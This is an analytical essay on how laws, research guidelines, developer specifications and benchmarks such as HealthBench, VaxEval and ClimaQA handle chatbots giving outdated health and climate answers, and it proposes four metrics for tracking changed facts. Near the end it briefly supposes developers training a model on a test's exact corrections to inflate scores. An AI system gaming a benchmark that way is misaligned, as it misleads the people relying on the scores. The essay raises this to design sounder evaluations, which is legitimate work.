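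A chatbot that explains the carbon budget is not high-risk under the EU AI Act. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and summarise the training data, but these duties do not include an accuracy standard for everyday answers.

### Rules for research and assessment

Reporting guidelines set out what researchers should disclose when they test a model, but authors have to follow them only if a journal requires it. CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (2025), covers studies of chatbots that summarise clinical evidence or give health advice. Under CHART, researchers should report the exact model and version, the dates they put questions to it, and how they defined a good answer. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers medical research on language models more broadly. Under it, researchers should report the dates of the oldest and newest text in the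 training and test data.

With those dates, a reader can judge whether a wrong answer might have been right when the model learned it. Neither guideline sets a pass mark, though, so a study that found half of a chatbot's answers outdated would comply if it reported its methods properly.

The RAISE recommendations (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) apply at an earlier stage, when researchers use AI to find and combine studies for a review. The researchers remain responsible for the review and should justify their use of AI, report it and make sure that it doesn't weaken the review's methods. Cochrane and three similar organisations endorsed RAISE in 2025, so it matters to anyone who wants to publish with them. RAISE protects reviews that chatbots may later draw on, but it doesn't cover the chatbots' answers.

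The IPCC has detailed rules on AI use for its special report on cities, the first report of the seventh assessment cycle, according to a background paper for an IPCC workshop in February 2026. Authors may use AI for tasks such as searching, translating and organising datasets, if they document and verify the results. They may not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. Each chapter team must declare its use of AI, and support staff check all submitted material for AI use and plagiarism. The UN Environment Programme was stricter with its latest *Global Environment Outlook*, requiring experts to get approval before using generative AI at all.

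The rules for the whole Seventh Assessment were still undecided at that workshop. The questions in the background paper include how anyone could reproduce in 2029 a finding made with a 2026 model that its provider has since changed or withdrawn, and when the IPCC should set mandatory standards or leave the choice to author teams. The workshop and a companion meeting produced recommendations for the IPCC to consider, according to the University of Reading's *IPCC Workshops Impact Report*. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (2026) also treats the use of AI to find and assess literature and communicate the results as something the IPCC still has to decide.

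Governments have spent little time on those choices. In March 2026 they postponed a review of the IPCC's general procedures to future sessions, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) reported. At their October session, they did not settle the disputed timetable or a budget for the rest of the cycle, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

### Producers and assessors of AI products

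In *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, Al Khourdajie (2025) proposes two roles for the IPCC. As a "producer", it would run validated AI tools itself, for example to screen papers or map a field of research. As an "assessor", it would judge AI-generated maps and syntheses that other researchers have published, as it does any other paper. The reason for using such tools is that there is so much research to review. IPCC reports cited about 60% of indexed climate studies in the first assessment and about 15% in the sixth.

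Al Khourdajie presents the roles as complementary and does not assign them to separate bodies, which leaves a conflict of interest. If an author team screens the literature with its own program and then rates the evidence as "robust", it is partly judging whether its own program missed anything. The IPCC could reduce this problem by having its technical support units run the tools and its chapter authors assess the results. The assessor role avoids the conflict, but authors would need to know enough about AI to spot a flawed method.

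The same essay advises outside developers who build chatbots on IPCC reports to copy key findings word for word, keep the confidence terms, cite the source and restrict the chatbot to IPCC texts. This advice helps preserve scientific confidence but works poorly for figures that change. A chatbot restricted to AR6 would still put the carbon budget at 500 GtCO₂ and cite the IPCC correctly. It would also need the yearly indicators, clearly labelled as not being an IPCC assessment.

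### What developers ask of their own models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how each company wants its models to behave. The companies use them to guide training, and no outside body enforces them.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks responses to factual questions from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also asks models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear, even if some people won't like the answer. Both approaches rule out adding "guidance can change" to every reply.

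OpenAI's ranking gives more practical direction, while Anthropic's wording is closer to the definition of calibration. Neither company sets a target for outdated answers, and both rely on the model detecting its own uncertainty. A model that confidently cites an outdated guideline has produced the outcome OpenAI ranks worst, without any sign that it should have hedged. In tests by Elbadry and colleagues, ordinary confidence scores barely separated changed facts from unchanged ones, so an instruction to be honest about uncertainty can't help much with outdated answers, and searching for the current guideline would help more.

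### How tests score uncertainty

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. Doctors wrote criteria for each one and gave them positive points for good features of an answer and negative points for bad ones. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of all positive points}}$$

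Suppose a conversation has three positive criteria worth 8, 8 and 4 points and one negative criterion worth −4. An answer that meets one 8-point criterion and the 4-point one, but also meets the negative one, scores (8 + 4 − 4)/20 = 0.4.

In all, 1,071 of the conversations are mainly about responding under uncertainty. Doctors sorted these into cases where more information could reduce the uncertainty, cases where nothing could, and cases with no uncertainty. A good answer includes a question about the missing detail in the first case, an acknowledgement of the limits of knowledge in the second and no hedging in the third. This is a sensible test of wording that penalises both needless caution and false confidence, but it doesn't measure calibration. The criteria also reflect medical advice in early 2025, so an answer that follows a later guideline could lose points.

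Early tests of climate answers used simpler questions and much weaker models than later ones. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) tested seven models in autumn 2023 on 300 questions from search data, lists of climate myths and Wikipedia. Three raters judged each answer on eight dimensions, covering 30 possible faults. Four dimensions concerned presentation (style, clarity, correct language and tone), and four concerned knowledge (accuracy, specificity, completeness and uncertainty). The models did well on presentation but much worse on knowledge.

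In a follow-up, describing the criteria in the prompt raised GPT-4's average mark for uncertainty from 2.73 to 2.92 and for accuracy from 3.77 to 3.92, but lowered its mark for style from 4.33 to 4.10. The models had to answer in three or four sentences, which left little room for qualifications.

The rubric by Bulian and colleagues has no separate mark for outdated answers. It puts up-to-date knowledge under specificity, together with whether an answer suits the user's location, so a low mark could mean an old figure or a missing local detail. GPT-4 supplied the raters with criticisms based on Wikipedia passages, and the raters' instructions discouraged extensive research. If the Wikipedia article was out of date, they could easily have missed an outdated answer.

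### The vaccine benchmark

Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, present VaxEval, a set of 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines. They checked the answers against official guidance and published research, then tested 13 models, seven in October 2024 and six in July 2025. Each model answered with three kinds of prompt:

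| Prompt | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 85.0% | 90.3% | 79.9% |
| Solved examples added | 86.9% | 90.2% | 81.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning requested | 86.1% | 70.6% | 78.2% |
| Average | 86.0% | 83.7% | 80.0% |

Chen and colleagues report that models were most accurate in English and that step-by-step reasoning made answers worse. Both results depend heavily on one cell of the table, where accuracy in a single language fell by 20 points. That fall could reflect badly formatted replies as much as a loss of medical knowledge. With the other two prompts, the models did best in Spanish, and in English, step-by-step reasoning gave slightly higher accuracy than the plain question. The questions also differed between languages. When Chen and colleagues checked two models on 100 matched questions, they found no significant difference between English and Chinese.

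Models correctly answered 93.0% of questions about common vaccine misconceptions, but 82.5% of those about doses and recommendations, the largest category. Chen and colleagues examined 150 wrong answers and found that about half gave a general statement that ignored a rule specific to the vaccine. Others got the interval between doses wrong or missed a reason not to vaccinate, such as pregnancy. Models are therefore weaker on schedules, which official bodies revise, than on misconceptions, for which the right answer seldom changes.

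VaxEval can't show how many of the wrong answers were outdated, because it doesn't record earlier recommendations. Chen and colleagues leave the handling of uncertainty and changing guidance to future work. Any question in their answer key about the US childhood schedule from before December 2025 would need checking again, and the key would have to specify the body whose advice counts as correct. Providers had deprecated eight of the 13 models by October 2025, before the paper appeared in June 2026.

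### Tests and users' questions

A model can do well on a climate test and still fail users who ask about things the test doesn't cover. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared about 6,000 climate questions that people had asked chatbots with about 3,100 from ClimaQA, a test that language models had generated from textbooks. A language model labelled every question by topic, the user's purpose and the form of answer expected.

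The share of questions about atmospheric science and climate processes was about 63 percentage points higher in the ClimaQA test than among users' questions. Factual questions made up about 60% of the test, compared with roughly 20% of users' questions. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing, and they asked about climate policy and the move to cleaner energy, topics that ClimaQA barely covers. The difference in purpose remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at atmospheric science.

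The comparison includes only one test, ClimaQA, so it doesn't fully support the paper's title. CLINB, whose questions came from a public climate chatbot, might have matched users' interests much better. Still, the result is a good reason to be cautious about tests built from textbooks, which contain mostly settled science, while answers about climate policy can change with an election or a court ruling.

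Liu and colleagues recommend AR6 as a source for better tests because its topics closely match what people ask about. Using it would improve the choice of topics, but the answers would reflect only what was known in 2021 and 2022. Liu and colleagues' three labels also don't record how fast an answer changes, so a test could match users' questions perfectly on all three and still include no question whose answer had changed in ten years.

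### Four measures for changed facts

None of these laws, guidelines, company documents or tests sets a maximum rate of outdated answers or requires calibration on recently changed facts. The EU AI Act comes closest, because it requires consistent accuracy throughout a system's life. A provider could declare an outdated-answer rate among its accuracy metrics, but the Act doesn't require this. Overall accuracy is not an adequate substitute, because a system can score well overall and still be wrong about the few facts that change.

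Four measures would reveal the problem. They require a list of facts or recommendations that have changed, with the current answer, the earlier answers and the date of each change. Testers would ask a chatbot the same questions every month, with its usual search tools on.

The outdated-answer rate is the share of N questions to which the chatbot gives an answer that used to be right:

$$\text{outdated-answer rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i \in O_i]$$

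Here a<sub>i</sub> is the chatbot's answer and O<sub>i</sub> is the set of earlier answers that are no longer correct. A chatbot can bring this rate to zero by never answering, so testers should also report its accuracy and how often it abstains.

The update delay is the time between the publication of a new answer, c<sub>i</sub>, and the first monthly test in which the chatbot gives it, u<sub>i</sub>:

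$$D_i = u_i - c_i$$

Some updates will not have appeared yet. Leaving them out would make the chatbot look faster than it is, so testers need a method that counts the waiting time so far. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate survival in a study that ends while some patients are still alive, and they use the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_k \le t}\left(1 - \frac{e_k}{n_k}\right)$$

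S(t) is the estimated share of changes that the chatbot still hasn't picked up after t months. Each t<sub>k</sub> is a delay at which the chatbot picked up at least one change, e<sub>k</sub> is the number of changes it picked up at that delay, and n<sub>k</sub> is the number that testers had followed for at least that long and that it hadn't picked up earlier. The median delay is the first t at which S(t) falls to one half or less.

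Calibration by time since change compares confidence with accuracy separately for recent and older changes. For each age group B<sub>b</sub>,

$$\text{gap}_b = \frac{1}{|B_b|}\sum_{i \in B_b}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)$$

where p̂<sub>i</sub> is the chatbot's confidence and y<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a current answer and 0 otherwise. A positive gap means overconfidence. Unlike the ECE, this measure keeps the direction of the error, though errors in opposite directions within a group can cancel out.

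The fourth measure is the share of J time-sensitive claims that carry a correct date:

$$\text{correct-date share} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf{1}[\hat{d}_j = d_j]$$

The correct date d<sub>j</sub> is the date the figure or advice applies to, according to its source, and d̂<sub>j</sub> is the date in the answer. A missing date counts as a failure.

The following results for an imaginary chatbot, with one claim per answer, show how the measures work:

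| Changed answer | Months since change | Answer today | Confidence | Months until update appeared | Date in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening age | 30 | Current | 90% | 14 | None |
| Drug dose | 24 | Current | 90% | 10 | Correct |
| Case definition | 18 | Outdated | 90% | Not yet | Correct |
| Carbon budget | 6 | Current | 80% | 1 | Correct |
| Flu vaccine advice | 3 | Outdated | 90% | Not yet | None |
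| Travel warning | 2 | Never correct | 70% | Not yet | Wrong |

Two of the six answers are outdated, so the outdated-answer rate is 33%. The travel warning is a different kind of error and doesn't count towards this rate. Three of the six claims (50%) carry a correct date. One of them is the outdated case definition, so readers can at least see how old that information is. The screening age is current, but readers can't tell because it has no date.

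The three updates that have appeared took 14, 10 and 1 months, an average of about eight. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which also counts the three updates that have not appeared, gives a median delay of 14 months. One of the six updates appeared after a month, which left 5/6 outstanding. Only three of the other five had been tracked for 10 months, and one of those three appeared at that point, so the estimated share outstanding fell to 5/6 × 2/3, or 56%. One of the remaining two appeared at month 14, which lowered the share to 28%, below half for the first time.

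For the three changes more than a year old, average confidence is 90% and accuracy is 67%, a gap of 23 percentage points. For the three recent changes, average confidence is 80% and accuracy is 33%, a gap of 47 points. The chatbot is slightly less confident about recent changes but much less accurate. Three answers per group are enough only for an illustration. Even with 100 answers in a group, an accuracy of 67% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

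Testers should also include questions whose old answers are still correct, so that a chatbot can't succeed by always choosing the newest document. Many of the questions should not mention a date, since people usually don't mention one when they ask.

### Who would maintain the test set

A test of changed facts needs updating as long as it is in use. Shekelle and colleagues estimated that half of guidelines were outdated after 5.8 years. If single recommendations became outdated at the same rate, a list of 1,000 would produce about 86 changes a year. The real number would probably be lower, because a revised guideline keeps much of its old advice. Finding 100 recent changes would thus require tracking well over 1,000 recommendations, or searching many guidelines, as in the search behind TempoMed-Bench. Software can propose the changes, but specialists would have to confirm them.

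Developers have the money and could run the test before each release. But they also benefit from good scores and could train a model on the exact corrections in the test, which would raise its scores without making its answers reflect the next change any sooner. University teams are more independent, but they tend to publish a test once and then stop working on it.

The bodies that issue advice know best when it changes. WHO could publish a dated list of replaced recommendations with each new guideline, and the scientists behind the yearly climate indicators could do the same for their figures. This would take them little work. Writing and grading the test questions would take more, and the IPCC is poorly placed to do it while its member governments struggle to agree on its budget. An official body also shouldn't be the only judge of whether a chatbot describes its advice correctly, particularly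 when other experts dispute that advice.

The best arrangement would therefore have issuing bodies publish their changes and an independent organisation with experience of keeping reviews up to date, such as Cochrane for medicine, write the questions and keep the newest ones secret. Developers could pay for the work through a common fund without seeing those questions in advance. The organisation would release old questions as it replaced them, so that outsiders could check its grading. For disputed advice, such as hepatitis B vaccination at birth, the answer key would hold a separate dated answer for each authority, and a chatbot would pass only if it attributed each position to the right authority.
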